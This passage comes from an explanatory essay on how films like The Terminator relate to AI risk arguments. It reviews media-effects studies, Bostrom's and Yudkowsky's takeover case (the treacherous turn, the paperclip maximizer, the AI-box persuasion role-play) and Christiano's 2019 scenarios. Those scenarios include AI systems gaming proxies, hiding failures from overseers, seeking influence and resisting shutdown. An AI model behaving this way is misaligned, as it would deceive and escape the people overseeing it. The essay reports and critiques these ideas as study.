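The complaints and the German figures can both be right. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues looked at all kinds of articles on AI in the serious press, while Javorsky and Yudkowsky were talking about articles on their own work. Checking their complaint would require counting the pictures in articles about AI catastrophe alone.

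### Do the films change opinions?

Both sides of the dispute assume that the image is powerful. The earliest good test of this assumption concerned autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a ban call them "killer robots", and supporters of the weapons accuse the campaigners of frightening the public with science fiction. The political scientist Charli Carpenter found in a survey that people's support for the idea of a ban campaign was unchanged whether she called it the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots or described it neutrally.

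She then ran a larger experiment with her colleague Kevin Young, which they describe in Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which science fiction films and series they had seen, including several about killer robots. Half answered these questions before giving their views on autonomous weapons and half afterwards, so that comparing the two halves would show any effect of being reminded of the films. Young and Carpenter also tested the phrase "killer robots" against other wording. Neither the phrase nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole.

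People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and more so if they had answered the film questions first. Young and Carpenter call this effect strong, but it appeared only among the most devoted fans. They chose to watch the films themselves, so their opposition could come from whatever made them fans. The effect of being reminded of the films is better evidence because the researchers controlled the order of the questions, but a result found in only one small group is more likely to be a fluke.

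*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested how pictures affect support for AI. In March 2020, the researchers gave 1,936 American adults a definition of AI and randomly varied what came with it. Some read that AI could solve many of the world's problems, some that it "could spell the end of humanity", some both and some neither. Each person also saw no pictures or one of three sets: Amazon's and Apple's voice assistants, two friendly robots, or the Skynet logo with a Terminator and Ultron, the villain of an *Avengers* film. The researchers then measured support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4.

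The pictures alone made no significant difference and accounted for about 0.2% of the variation in opinion. The text had a slightly larger effect. People who read the hopeful sentence averaged 2.59 and those who read the frightening one averaged 2.41, a difference of 0.17 standard deviations, which researchers normally call small. Neither group differed significantly from people who read no such sentence, who averaged 2.50.

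Pictures did have a small effect when combined with text. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw Skynet and Ultron next to the frightening sentence, and highest, at 2.70, among those who saw the voice assistants next to the hopeful one. This gap of about half a point can mislead because it is between the two most extreme of sixteen groups. Those groups also differed in both text and picture, so only part of the gap can come from Skynet. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people may need a sentence alongside such a picture to know what to conclude from it.

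These experiments could measure the effect of a reminder but not the effect of growing up with the films, because most participants, including those who saw no picture, will have known about killer robots for years. Whole films may also have more effect than stills, and that effect need not be fear. Markus Appel and colleagues showed people either a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role or a control film, and those who watched the robot film came away with a clearer understanding of such machines.

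Fiction may also affect what people are willing to do about a danger. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* reports three experiments in which dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. The stories did not reduce people's trust in politics, though dystopian fiction is often supposed to do so. The experiments tested dystopian stories in general, not stories about AI, so it would be interesting to know whether the result applies to *Terminator 2*, in which the heroes try to save the world by destroying a company's research.

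### What surveys and interviews add

Surveys can cover longer exposure to fiction, but they have trouble separating cause from effect. Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022), in *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, surveyed 1,222 Americans. Those who thought that films and games depict AI realistically were more likely to imagine AIs as apocalyptic robots. The films and games may have persuaded them, or they may have found apocalyptic stories realistic because they already expected an apocalypse.

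*Scary Robots*, by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, surveyed 1,078 people in Britain about eight common stories about AI, including an uprising. Of the respondents, 44% had heard the uprising story, 45% were concerned by it, and 30% thought it likely to come true, against 16% who thought it unlikely. The 30% were not necessarily expecting something like *The Terminator*, because the sentence they read said that AI "might enable computers to become more powerful than us", which mentions no violence and which many AI researchers would accept.

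The survey also offers little evidence that people had the film in mind. A quarter of those who described AI in their own words mentioned robots, but only 14 respondents mentioned fiction and two named *The Terminator*. Six named Steven Spielberg's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, about a robot boy. More people worried about becoming dependent on machines and being replaced by them (51%) than about an uprising.

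More recent interviews help explain how a film can be so familiar and yet persuade so few people. In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students of non-technical subjects in Budapest, half before ChatGPT's release and half in 2024 and 2025. They asked the students to imagine a terrible and a wonderful future with AI, and separately asked what they expected to happen. For the terrible future, many thought of *The Terminator* first, although 45 of the 60 did not like science fiction. About a third used a film as shorthand, including one who answered, "Like the Matrix!"

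The people Vicsek and Pinter studied rarely meant their references to science fiction films as forecasts. Most treated the films as illustrations and thought milder versions of the same problems might be real. They had much more trouble imagining a wonderful future, and offered vague hopes such as better healthcare. Vicsek and Pinter conclude that science fiction affects what people can picture more directly than what they expect. They studied young, educated city dwellers, but their account fits the survey experiments well, since a person who already treats Skynet as shorthand won't change their mind on seeing its logo.

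If so, advocates on either side can expect little from the comparison. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them, and existential risk came last in every demographic group. The test compared themes, not films, and people can believe a message without being mobilized by it. Still, the results don't suggest that showing people the end of the world would start a movement.

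The critics' fear that talk of Terminators distracts from present harms also has little support. In a study by Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues, people remained aware of AI's current harms after reading apocalyptic warnings, according to a University of Zurich press release by Nathalie Huber.

### Why advocates disown the film

skluug's defence of the comparison appeals first of all to honesty. Yglesias had asked Piper whether the threat in the film was "for real", and skluug would have answered yes, apart from the time travel. Yglesias makes a more practical case. Few people will read *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the subject, which Yglesias admits he "kinda skimmed", but a great many people like the films. He even drafts some small talk for AI safety researchers, in which they explain that they don't worry about androids with shotguns but do worry about a defence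 system that decides humanity is the threat.

Yglesias also thinks the films get the politics right. In *Terminator 2*, Sarah Connor tries to prevent the war by destroying the research behind Skynet, but the third film reveals that she only delayed it. He argues that military rivals would keep building such systems whatever one country did, and that armies would never accept Asimov's laws because they want machines that can kill. The remaining option is to work out how to make a powerful AI safe.

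Others draw different lessons from the same films. Reynolds (2023), in *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI*, quotes Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defence, who asked how America would respond "if our competitors go to Terminators" that decide faster than people do. Reynolds worries that such talk makes an arms race sound necessary and draws attention away from duller military uses of AI, such as software that sorts data and suggests targets. Yglesias and Work are both thinking of rivalry between states, but the film can support calls for safety research as easily as calls to build weapons faster.

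One of Yglesias's arguments is weak. He treats the irritation of AI researchers who see no danger as good evidence that worried researchers should embrace the films. The irritated researchers evidently believe the films influence the public, but judging by the experiments, they may be overestimating that influence.

skluug guesses that so many advocates reject the comparison, even though it seems to help them, because people think the film is silly and advocates don't want AI risk to seem silly too. skluug accuses them of motivated reasoning rather than lying, and expects the tactic to backfire. People find the plot silly largely because a machine exterminates humanity in it, so an advocate who denies the resemblance and then describes a machine exterminating humanity will sound either confused or evasive.

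Piper's answer on the podcast gives this guess some support. She said that "crazy sci-fi" had damaged work on AI risk because people who think of it will find the whole subject ridiculous. This is a reason to avoid the comparison whether or not it is accurate. She also made a factual objection about the robots' loathing, which was mistaken.

But a mistaken objection can also come from misremembering the film. Under skluug's post, a commenter who was evidently Matthews accepted the criticism and admitted that he "had not seen Terminator in a while". Harris gave another reason, saying that opponents often used the Hollywood scenario as a straw man. People can reject a caricature of their view without being embarrassed by the view itself. The available evidence therefore shows that some advocates were thinking about reputation, but not how much it influenced them.

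A better test of the suggestion is whether the film and the research differ in ways that would justify rejecting the comparison anyway. Time travel doesn't justify rejecting it because, as skluug says, nobody who asks whether AI risk is like *The Terminator* is asking whether a cyborg will visit the past. The androids are a better reason for caution, because they fill most of the screen time and many people equate AI with robots. But an advocate can address this in one sentence, as Yglesias does when making small talk.

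The war between humans and machines is a more serious difference. In the film, people survive a nuclear attack, fight back with guns and explosives, and are about to win by 2029. A superintelligence would be far more capable than its opponents. skluug points out that Skynet never does anything especially clever, probably because there would be no film if humans had no chance. skluug concludes that the real risk is "worse than Terminator" rather than unlike it.

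The difference also affects what people should do. Humanity could learn from the disaster if it could expect to lose the first battle and recover, but if the AI would win outright, people have to prevent the disaster beforehand. An advocate who explains this is correcting the film on an important point. Someone who mainly wanted to sound moderate would be unlikely to volunteer that the real danger is worse than the one in the film.

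Skynet's route to power differs too. The US military gives it control of the nuclear arsenal, so a viewer may reasonably think that the solution is to keep AI away from the missiles. That would prevent the war in the film but do much less against an AI that gained influence through money, persuasion or hacking.

The comparison is weakest for scenarios without a sudden attack. skluug concedes that the films depict only one kind of failure, in which a single system quickly becomes powerful enough to endanger everyone, and that other researchers consider different kinds more likely. The researcher Paul Christiano, for instance, described two scenarios in 2019 and later said that only the second was really like *The Terminator*. Advocates who expect a slower loss of control therefore have a good reason to reject the comparison, apart from any worry about looking silly. People who learned about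 AI risk from the films would watch for one machine that fights back when its operators try to switch it off, and they could easily overlook a failure in which nobody tries to switch anything off.

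## How Yudkowsky and Bostrom rebuilt the takeover story as an argument

Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky did more than anyone else to turn AI takeover from a plot into an argument, and both warned against learning about the future from films. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) described a *good-story bias*. Writers choose plots that entertain, so if people judge which futures are realistic partly by films and novels, entertaining futures will feel familiar and people will overestimate their probability. Bostrom asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humankind goes extinct without warning or successors. He thought such an extinction might be much more probable than a war in which heroes defeat robot warriors, though it would make a dull film.

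Swimmers have a similar problem. Anyone who has seen *Jaws* knows to look for a fin, but rip currents kill far more people than sharks do, and there is no famous film about them. A swimmer who realizes this should worry less about sharks and more about rip currents.

Bostrom put the bias forward as a supposition, without experimental support, and didn't say how large the correction should be. The direction of the correction is also less clear than he suggests. He thought it might raise the probability of existential risks as a group. But films also leave out the dullest future, in which nothing terrible happens, so correcting for the bias could instead lower that probability.

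In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), Yudkowsky wrote that when advanced AI came up in conversation, people mentioned the Terminator films, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots more than half the time. He called this *generalizing from fictional evidence*, a phrase he coined in a 2003 talk, according to LessWrong's *Generalization from fictional evidence*.

Yudkowsky says that people cite the plot as a precedent, as if it had happened on another planet much like Earth, even though they don't believe the films. Nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of Skynet's attack. He caught himself treating fiction as evidence too. When someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel to make a point about brain-computer interfaces, Yudkowsky objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, then remembered that the character did not exist.

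In Yudkowsky's view, most of the harm comes at the start of a discussion, when people choose which possibilities to consider. He measures evidence in bits, where each bit doubles the odds of a claim. A story as detailed as *The Matrix* might start at odds of 1 to 2<sup>100</sup>. After 98 bits of evidence the odds would be 1 to 4, and seven more bits would make them 32 to 1 in favour. Nearly all the evidence is needed just to make the story worth discussing, and people who open with "Will it be like *The Matrix*?" are discussing it without that evidence.

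Such a question does harm even if the answer is no, because it takes attention away from other risks. Suppose a patient who has just watched a documentary about a rare tropical disease asks the doctor about it. The doctor spends the appointment ruling it out, and they never discuss the patient's new blood pressure tablets.

Yudkowsky also claimed that glimpsing a single word can strongly influence people's estimates of probability, and wondered how much damage a two-hour film could do. The experiments on killer robots don't support so large an effect. His claim about starting points has better support, since *The Terminator* came to mind first for many of the students in the Budapest interviews.

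### From haste to alarm

Yudkowsky wanted to build a superintelligence before he came to fear one, so the Terminator films are a poor explanation of his fear. In November 1996, when he was 17, he announced some new web pages in a mailing-list message, *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996). One page gave "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" as an interim meaning of life.

In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Yudkowsky reconstructed the argument he had used in 1997. He had reasoned that if life has no meaning, every outcome is worth zero, so that possibility cannot affect any decision. If life does have a meaning, people have failed to find it, but a superintelligence could. Either way, one should build the superintelligence. He also believed that it would automatically do what was right, so it would exterminate humanity only if that was right. Looking back, he found more flaws in this argument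 than he could count. The main one was the assumption that an argument able to compel any mind must be what people mean by "right".

Yudkowsky was also in a hurry because he feared a war fought with nanotechnology, machines built on the scale of molecules. In an early text, quoted in the forum post *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, he gave humanity at most a 30% chance of surviving until the Singularity. He expected such a war before 2015 and said this was why he wasn't "picky about what kind of Singularity I'll accept".

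Bostrom disagreed with Yudkowsky about morality, writing on a mailing list in December 1998 that he was not at all certain that "being superintelligent implies being moral", since some very intelligent people are also very wicked. He wanted programmers to build in strong moral drives and a high value on human survival. Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer". He wanted programmers to make the AI look for correct answers, and thought it would be immoral to ensure that it was kind to humans. He challenged Bostrom to define "human", and imagined a machine with a bad definition that kept people alive forever and forbade them even to relieve their boredom. Norbert Wiener had already described this danger of literal instructions, but in 1998 Yudkowsky used it as a reason not to give the machine human values at all.

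In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) proposed an institution to bring about the Singularity, and the Singularity Institute followed in July 2000. He began to have doubts that same year. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he recalls thinking that some people, presumably including the institute's funder, Brian Atkins, might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. He saw this as a small flaw in a perfect theory and tried to fix it by designing a fallback morality for the AI, which required him for the first time to describe a morality precisely enough to program.

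This work led to Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a long technical design for a benevolent AI, with a section on film clichés about AI. But the more he worked on the problem, the harder it looked. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he places the turning point in late 2002, when he knew he had to stop and say, "I'm not ready."

Most of this story comes from Yudkowsky's own recollections, and he warns that he doesn't trust his memory of the old arguments, but the emails confirm where he started. He gave up a belief on which he had founded an organization, which makes his later view more credible than if he had always held it. But he changed his mind after trying and failing to specify a morality, without any experimental result. He also revised only half of his position. He stopped looking forward to the Singularity, which in 1998 he had compared to a three-billion-ton truck that nobody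 could stop, but he still expected something that powerful. Fiction may have contributed more to the half he kept, since Vinge, who had done much to popularize the Singularity, was a science fiction writer as well as a mathematician.

Others look for the explanation in Yudkowsky's character. Watkins's *The guru of the AI apocalypse* (2025) accuses him in its subtitle of confusing "a very human obsession with death" with a fear of a "techno-deity". Such an obsession would explain his haste in the 1990s as well as it explains his alarm since then, so it is poor evidence of whether either was justified.

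Bostrom had always doubted that a superintelligence would be good, but he too wanted it early. In 2002 he ranked the ways humanity might suddenly go extinct, roughly by probability. He put a badly programmed superintelligence fourth, after deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and someone switching off the computer simulation we might live in. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) reasoned that people would probably have to face superintelligence sooner or later, and that it could protect them from nanotechnology if it came first. He concluded that they should build it "with great care, as soon as possible".

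Bostrom and Yudkowsky worked together, including on *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two people who had never met. By the time Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, how to control a superintelligent machine had become his main subject.

### The argument of *Superintelligence*

The book combines two forecasts about how AI will develop with two claims about goals, and concludes that catastrophe is the default.

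One forecast is *discontinuous progress*, a sudden large jump in AI capability. Bostrom argued in 2003 that reaching human-level AI would be much harder than going from there to superintelligence, and that the last stage might take days. A machine with human abilities could improve its own code and design better hardware, as in Good's intelligence explosion, and could easily copy itself. In the book, Bostrom considers transitions lasting from minutes to decades, but thinks a very slow one improbable.

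The economist Robin Hanson disputed this forecast with Yudkowsky in 2008. Hanson asked readers to imagine that a company called UberTool wants them to invest. It plans to use its tools to improve its own tools until its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of success. Yudkowsky answered that the company would need something on the scale of the invention of animal or human brains, and he thought a self-improving AI would qualify. History supports the investor's doubts, since many companies use their own products and none has taken over the economy, but no company has ever sold a product that could do all of its engineers' work.

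The other forecast, that one system will gain a *decisive advantage*, depends heavily on speed. Suppose the leading project is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If it takes ten years to get from human-level AI to superintelligence, that lead means little, because rivals have time to copy, spy or catch up. But if it takes a week, the leader will have a superintelligence before anyone else has human-level AI. Bostrom thought such a system might well be unrivalled and could thwart any attempt to interfere with its main goal.

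He thought isolating the computer might not help, because the AI might persuade its keepers to let it out. As "preliminary experimental evidence" he cited a role-play that Yudkowsky organized in 2002, in which Yudkowsky played the AI and had to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing it. The AI had two hours and nothing of value to offer, according to The Spectator, and at least two gatekeepers let it out. Yudkowsky kept the transcripts secret, so outsiders can't check what persuaded them. The experiment is weak evidence about superintelligence, but it is a reason to doubt anyone who is sure they would never let an AI out.

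A powerful machine is dangerous only if it has the wrong goals. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom defended the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that a system of any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. As Danaher explains in *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), an agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. When someone buys a train ticket to visit their mother, the visit is the final goal and getting the ticket is an instrumental one.

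Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about pain in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. People may call him irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning how to get what he wants. So even if a perfectly rational being would discover moral truths and act on them, a being that is intelligent in Bostrom's sense might not.

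The orthogonality thesis is weaker than its name suggests. It is about which minds are possible, and Bostrom admits that it leaves open how easy any of them would be to build. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defended an even narrower version, partly by arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could physically exist. On Econlib (2016), the economist Bryan Caplan replied to Yudkowsky's list of premises, which included orthogonality. He agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but found the rest of that premise too "jargony" to be sure whether he agreed. If Caplan's plain version captures the main point, as it seems to, the Greek-sounding name has made a modest claim look more technical than it is.

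*Instrumental convergence* then explains why so many different goals would be dangerous. Bostrom lists five things that would help an agent achieve almost any final goal: staying in existence, keeping that goal unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving its technology and acquiring resources. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had earlier called such tendencies "basic drives". Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People don't normally have an urge to fill in their tax returns, but they do it because failing to would interfere with everything else they want.

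Bostrom cautions that an agent surrounded by equally powerful rivals might lose more than it gains by expanding, and he says that nobody yet fully understands how such rivalry would affect its reasoning. Instrumental convergence therefore supports the case for takeover most strongly if one system already has a decisive advantage. If no system gains such an advantage, the danger from an AI's goals is less certain.

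Together, the premises imply that the first superintelligence could impose its goals on everyone, that these goals need not include human welfare, and that almost any goal would give it a reason to take the resources people live on. Bostrom uses *catastrophe by default* to mean that this will happen unless someone gives the machine suitable goals or keeps it under control.

This last step requires more than the orthogonality thesis. Even if a superintelligence could have any goal, the one people build might have a harmless goal, since they will be trying to make it useful. Bostrom therefore argues that it is probably easier to build a machine that values only the decimals of pi than one that values human welfare. His argument relies heavily on this comparison, and philosophy alone cannot settle whether it is right, because that depends on how people build AI. Researchers such as Paul Christiano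 later questioned both the comparison and the forecast of a sudden jump.

Bostrom argues that testing a machine before using it might not show whether it is safe. A machine with a harmful goal might cooperate as long as cooperation served the goal. Once it expected to do better by destroying humanity, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn". In the book he calls this the treacherous turn. It is a fair warning to anyone who relies on tests, but it also makes the argument harder to refute, because good behaviour would be consistent with both a safe machine and a harmful one that was still cooperating.

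### One million paperclips

Bostrom's 2003 paper contains the example that made the argument famous. Suppose a company gives an AI the goal of having as many paperclips as possible. LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* suggests that while the AI has roughly human abilities, it might collect paperclips, earn money to buy them or start manufacturing them. At this stage, the company's owners may be very pleased with it.

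A cleverer machine would make more paperclips, so the AI improves itself. It also foresees that its owners will eventually have enough paperclips and will want to switch it off or change its goal. Either would mean fewer paperclips, so it behaves well until they can no longer stop it. Then it turns the Earth, and after that more and more of space, into paperclip factories. People die because they might interfere and because their bodies and their planet are made of useful material. Without a decisive advantage, the AI would be stopped much earlier, when somebody noticed the missing steel.

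In the book, Bostrom argues that asking for only one million paperclips need not make the AI safer. Suppose the AI scores 1 if there are a million good paperclips and 0 otherwise, and always chooses the action with the highest expected score. After making the last one, it is 99.9999% sure that it has succeeded, because it may have miscounted or its sensors may be faulty. Its expected score is therefore 0.999999. If counting again removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt, the expected score rises to 0.9999999, so the AI has a reason to keep checking.

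That is a gain of less than one in a million, but no other action would gain the AI more, because it places no value on the electricity, the factory or the people outside. So it keeps counting and acquires more resources to build better sensors and guard the pile. Bostrom had made the same point in 2012, in a footnote about a machine whose goal was just 32 paperclips.

The footnote includes the condition that the agent loses nothing it cares about by using extra resources. A designer could add a small penalty for using resources, or tell the AI to stop once it is 99% sure it has met its goal. The penalty would have to cover every harmful side effect, including those the designer hadn't thought of. The 99% rule would end the counting, but it would give the AI no reason to prefer a modest plan to a ruinous one that also reached 99%. Bostrom's example shows that limiting the number of paperclips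 doesn't limit what the machine does to make them, but it doesn't show that every kind of limit would fail.

### What changed from the films

In this version, the machine destroys people out of indifference. Yudkowsky wrote, in the premises that Caplan answered, that an AI "doesn't need to specifically hate you to hurt you". This clearly departs from *R.U.R.*, but less so from *The Terminator*, since Skynet has no hatred either. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's main improvement was explaining why the machine protects itself, which the films leave unclear.

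Yudkowsky also replaced the war with a sudden takeover. He complained that *The Matrix* makes people think of robot armies that defeat humanity after a long struggle, when they should imagine "a superintelligence snapping nanotechnological fingers". His version has no human resistance, and good-story bias would explain why Hollywood added it.

Bostrom keeps the single machine, the single moment when it escapes control and the threat of total defeat. He justifies all three by arguing that a sudden jump in capability would leave one system far ahead of everyone else. People can examine that reason and reject it, which makes it a clear advance on a screenwriter's choice. But a lone villain and a decisive moment also make a good story, so by Bostrom's own rule they deserve extra suspicion.

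Bostrom knew of a less dramatic alternative. An appendix to his 2002 paper sets out, in eleven steps, how beings that devote themselves only to productive work could outcompete those that spend time on anything people value, until little of value is left. He described the steps as something like "a suggestive narrative minus literary embellishments". *Superintelligence* has a chapter on worlds with many powerful AIs, but most of the book is about a single powerful AI. Bostrom may have concentrated on the sudden disaster because it would leave no time to correct mistakes, which makes preparation more urgent. He may also have found it easier to imagine. His publications fit both explanations.

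### Is the paperclip machine just another story?

In a 2015 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), the sociologist Steve Fuller doubted that the paperclip machine is a good starting point for thinking about existential risk. He thought a disaster was much more likely to kill a substantial part of humanity than to kill everyone. Yudkowsky's own essay can be used to strengthen this objection, because he complains there that a storyteller has to follow a single line through the future and can never say "I don't know". The paperclip story follows one machine with one goal to one end, and people remember it far better than they remember the premises.

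The usual reply is that the paperclip machine only illustrates an argument that stands without it. The wiki explains that paperclips make a good example because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because paperclips, unlike curing cancer or winning wars, stir little emotion. A magazine article that Innovation Toronto reprinted as *Techies do not believe that artificial intelligence will run out of control* begins by conceding that the scenario "does not sound terribly frightening". Bostrom also uses machines that calculate the decimals of pi or count the grains of sand on a Philippine island. His reasoning is the same in each case, so a critic who rejected all these examples would still have to answer his premises.

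This reply is right about the logic, but an illustration can still change what people think the argument is. A later LessWrong page, also called *Paperclip maximizer*, credits the idea to Yudkowsky and says that many people misunderstood it. They imagined an AI that someone had told to make paperclips, and concluded that the danger was a badly chosen instruction. Yudkowsky has since said that he meant an AI that people had given some other goal, but that ended up wanting something that looked completely arbitrary to them.

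Readers aren't entirely to blame, because Bostrom's 2003 paper describes well-meaning programmers who make a big mistake in designing the machine's goals. But the two versions require different precautions. People who worry only about bad instructions will check the instructions, and may feel safe once they have found good ones. In Yudkowsky's version, the machine could still pursue a different goal even if the instructions were perfect.

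## Christiano's 2019 scenarios and the change in the case for AI risk

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique of training AI on human feedback, begins his essay *What failure looks like* (2019) with the "stereotyped image of AI catastrophe", in which a powerful, malicious AI takes its creators by surprise and quickly gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. He thought failure would probably look different, and described two scenarios he considered more realistic. In one, AI systems follow bad instructions, and in the other, they have goals that nobody gave them.

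The stereotype of a malicious AI that surprises its creators and gains a decisive advantage combines research with fiction. The surprise and the decisive advantage come from Bostrom, but his machine is indifferent to people, and the malice comes from fiction. Christiano assumed that many AI systems, instead of one, would already be in wide use when disaster struck. He didn't rule out the older scenario, and wrote that he would expect something closer to the "caricature" if AI improved fast enough. He also said that none of his concerns were new.

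### When the measure replaces the goal

The first part of the essay depends on the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try out different messages and keep the ones that work. But trial and error is little use to a friend who wants to help Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. Nobody can quickly check whether the friend's advice was good, so the friend needs to understand both politics and Bob.

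Machine learning is largely trial and error on an enormous scale, so Christiano expects it to help much more with the first kind of task. People will therefore train AI systems on *proxies*, measurable stand-ins for what they care about. A city that wants less crime might train a system to reduce the number of reported crimes. The system could do this by preventing crimes, but also by discouraging people from reporting them.

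Donald Hobson, commenting on the essay, imagined an AI that reduces reported crime by making the report form longer. He thought the police would soon spot the trick and forbid it, and that the AI would need many more attempts to find one that nobody could see. He therefore expected any mismatch between the AI's goals and people's to remain fairly small.

Christiano agrees that such repairs would work for a while. But as the systems grow more complicated, people can no longer work out the repairs themselves, so they use AI for that too. That AI also needs a measurable goal, such as how safe people say they feel, and it can meet that goal by hiding police failures.

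The same thing happens throughout society. Companies profit by manipulating customers and regulators. Rich investors try to do some good with their money, and their advisers trick them into thinking they have succeeded. People really are getting richer, so educated observers disagree about whether anything is wrong. A country that slows down falls behind its rivals. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that humans have lost control, but eventually human intentions have little effect on where society is going. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper", and other researchers later developed a similar idea called gradual disempowerment.

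One commenter, Zvi, asked whether this was a future catastrophe or just a description of current events. Another, Tobias Baumann, pointed out that organizations have always pursued what they can measure, and that people have usually managed to limit the damage. He also thought that a machine with general intelligence should be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure. Christiano replied that he was describing what was most likely to go wrong with machine learning, and that AI in general need not have this weakness.

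Christiano's first scenario depends on a technical question, whether developers will find a way to train AI systems on what people want instead of a proxy for it. The scenario's familiarity doesn't help answer that question. Most people have dealt with a call centre or a school where staff focused too much on statistics, and those memories can make the scenario seem likely, just as films can make a robot war seem likely.

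### Systems that seek influence

In the second part, things can go wrong even if the measure is perfect. Training produces a huge number of *policies*, or ways of behaving, and keeps adjusting the ones that score well. Some might aim to gain influence, and these would score well too, because people give more responsibility to systems that perform well. An employee who plans to embezzle has as much reason to impress the boss as an honest one, so good performance reviews don't show which of them can be trusted with money.

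Christiano didn't know how often training would produce such policies. One reason to fear them is that far more goals would lead an AI to seek influence than would match what its developers intend. But training changes policies gradually, so it might produce one that roughly does what people want before any policy is capable enough to benefit from pretending to. Still, he found it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default.

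In Christiano's second scenario, influence-seeking behavior would be hard to get rid of if it emerged in training. People could give more responsibility to AI systems that seem honest, but this would reward systems for seeming honest whether or not they were. They could build other AI systems to watch for the problem, but those would come from the same kind of training and could develop the same behavior.

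In Christiano's scenario, influence-seeking systems would mostly make themselves useful for a long time. Now and then one would fail in public. An automated company might take its customers' money and disappear, or an automated police system might resist being shut down. People would fix each failure and learn from it. But Christiano warns that if people are good at catching small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would persuade them to do something drastic.

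In this scenario, society eventually depends so heavily on AI that it couldn't recover if many systems failed at once. The systems then have more to gain from a catastrophe than from continuing to cooperate. Christiano expects the catastrophe to come during a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster. A few systems misbehave in response to the shock, which makes it worse and pushes others into situations that their training did not prepare them for. People panic and add to the confusion. Similar chain reactions happen without AI, but in this case powerful systems that nobody can remove are still seeking influence afterwards. He calls this "going out with a bang", but says it could also happen quietly, for example if a general might one day give an order and find that the automated army ignores it.

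The researcher Richard Ngo objected that the most influential systems would also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they might police each other. He compared them to the world's leaders, who could all launch coups on the same day but have no way to coordinate. Wei Dai, another commenter, answered that such failures don't need much coordination, citing China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power for themselves. The disagreement is about whether each system could expect to do better in the chaos than under the existing order, and Ngo said he was quite uncertain about this.

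Ngo later reread Christiano's essay for an example to quote, but found it "all very vague" and lowered his confidence in the scenario. For instance, Christiano hadn't said whether AI systems would need to control the armed forces. Christiano had written that any precise vision of the catastrophe would be highly unlikely. That is true of any detailed scenario, but the vagueness makes it harder to say what evidence would count against him.

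Christiano's second scenario is also closer to Bostrom's than the talk of stereotypes suggests. Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out in the comments that it follows the same sequence as Bostrom's treacherous turn. Christiano's main change was to replace one deceptive machine with many, so the story no longer needed a sudden jump in capability.

### How Vox retold the scenarios

Dylan Matthews wrote a Vox article about this essay in which he rejected the comparison between its scenarios and *The Terminator*. Christiano thought Matthews had described the first part of the essay fairly well but had misunderstood the second.

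The word "influence" caused the trouble. Matthews explained that the best way to achieve a goal is often to influence other people, as a startup founder must influence investors and engineers. He concluded that machine learning would produce programs that are extremely good at influencing people. In Christiano's sense, a system that commands an army has influence even if it never persuades anyone, but a reader of Matthews's explanation would probably picture a very persuasive chatbot.

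Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, noticed the mistake and thought Christiano was partly to blame. He wrote that Christiano's wording "systematically misleads readers" into thinking that no robot armies seize control of the world. Christiano agreed that the word "influence" probably gave people the wrong idea. He said that control of the military was a central example of what he meant, and that the second part "really is more like Terminator".

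He still had a reason for saying little about robot armies. He argued that by the time they exist, it is much too late, and that people who picture them tend to ask how to stop an AI from killing everyone. He thought developers could probably train an AI not to do anything so obvious. The harder problem was an AI whose results looked fine to people who no longer understood what it was doing. He worried that readers who thought about killer robots would solve the easier problem and relax.

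The exchange also showed that the first scenario was much less gradual than it sounds. Christiano agreed with Shulman that a robot takeover would follow, perhaps about a year after things had gone wrong, because AI would by then be improving so quickly. The decline that seems long in the essay could therefore be short in calendar time. Christiano admitted that he had been misleading about this because he had concentrated on the period when people could still do something.

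Vox's readers therefore got a scenario less like *The Terminator* than Christiano intended. He couldn't tell whether Matthews had misunderstood the second part first, or had started from the first part and then made the second fit. This is only one article, and the essay was easy to misread this way, but it shows that trying to get away from a film can distort a scenario just as the film can. Comparing the second part with *The Terminator* might have led Matthews to ask who controls the weapons.

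### What happened to Bostrom's premises

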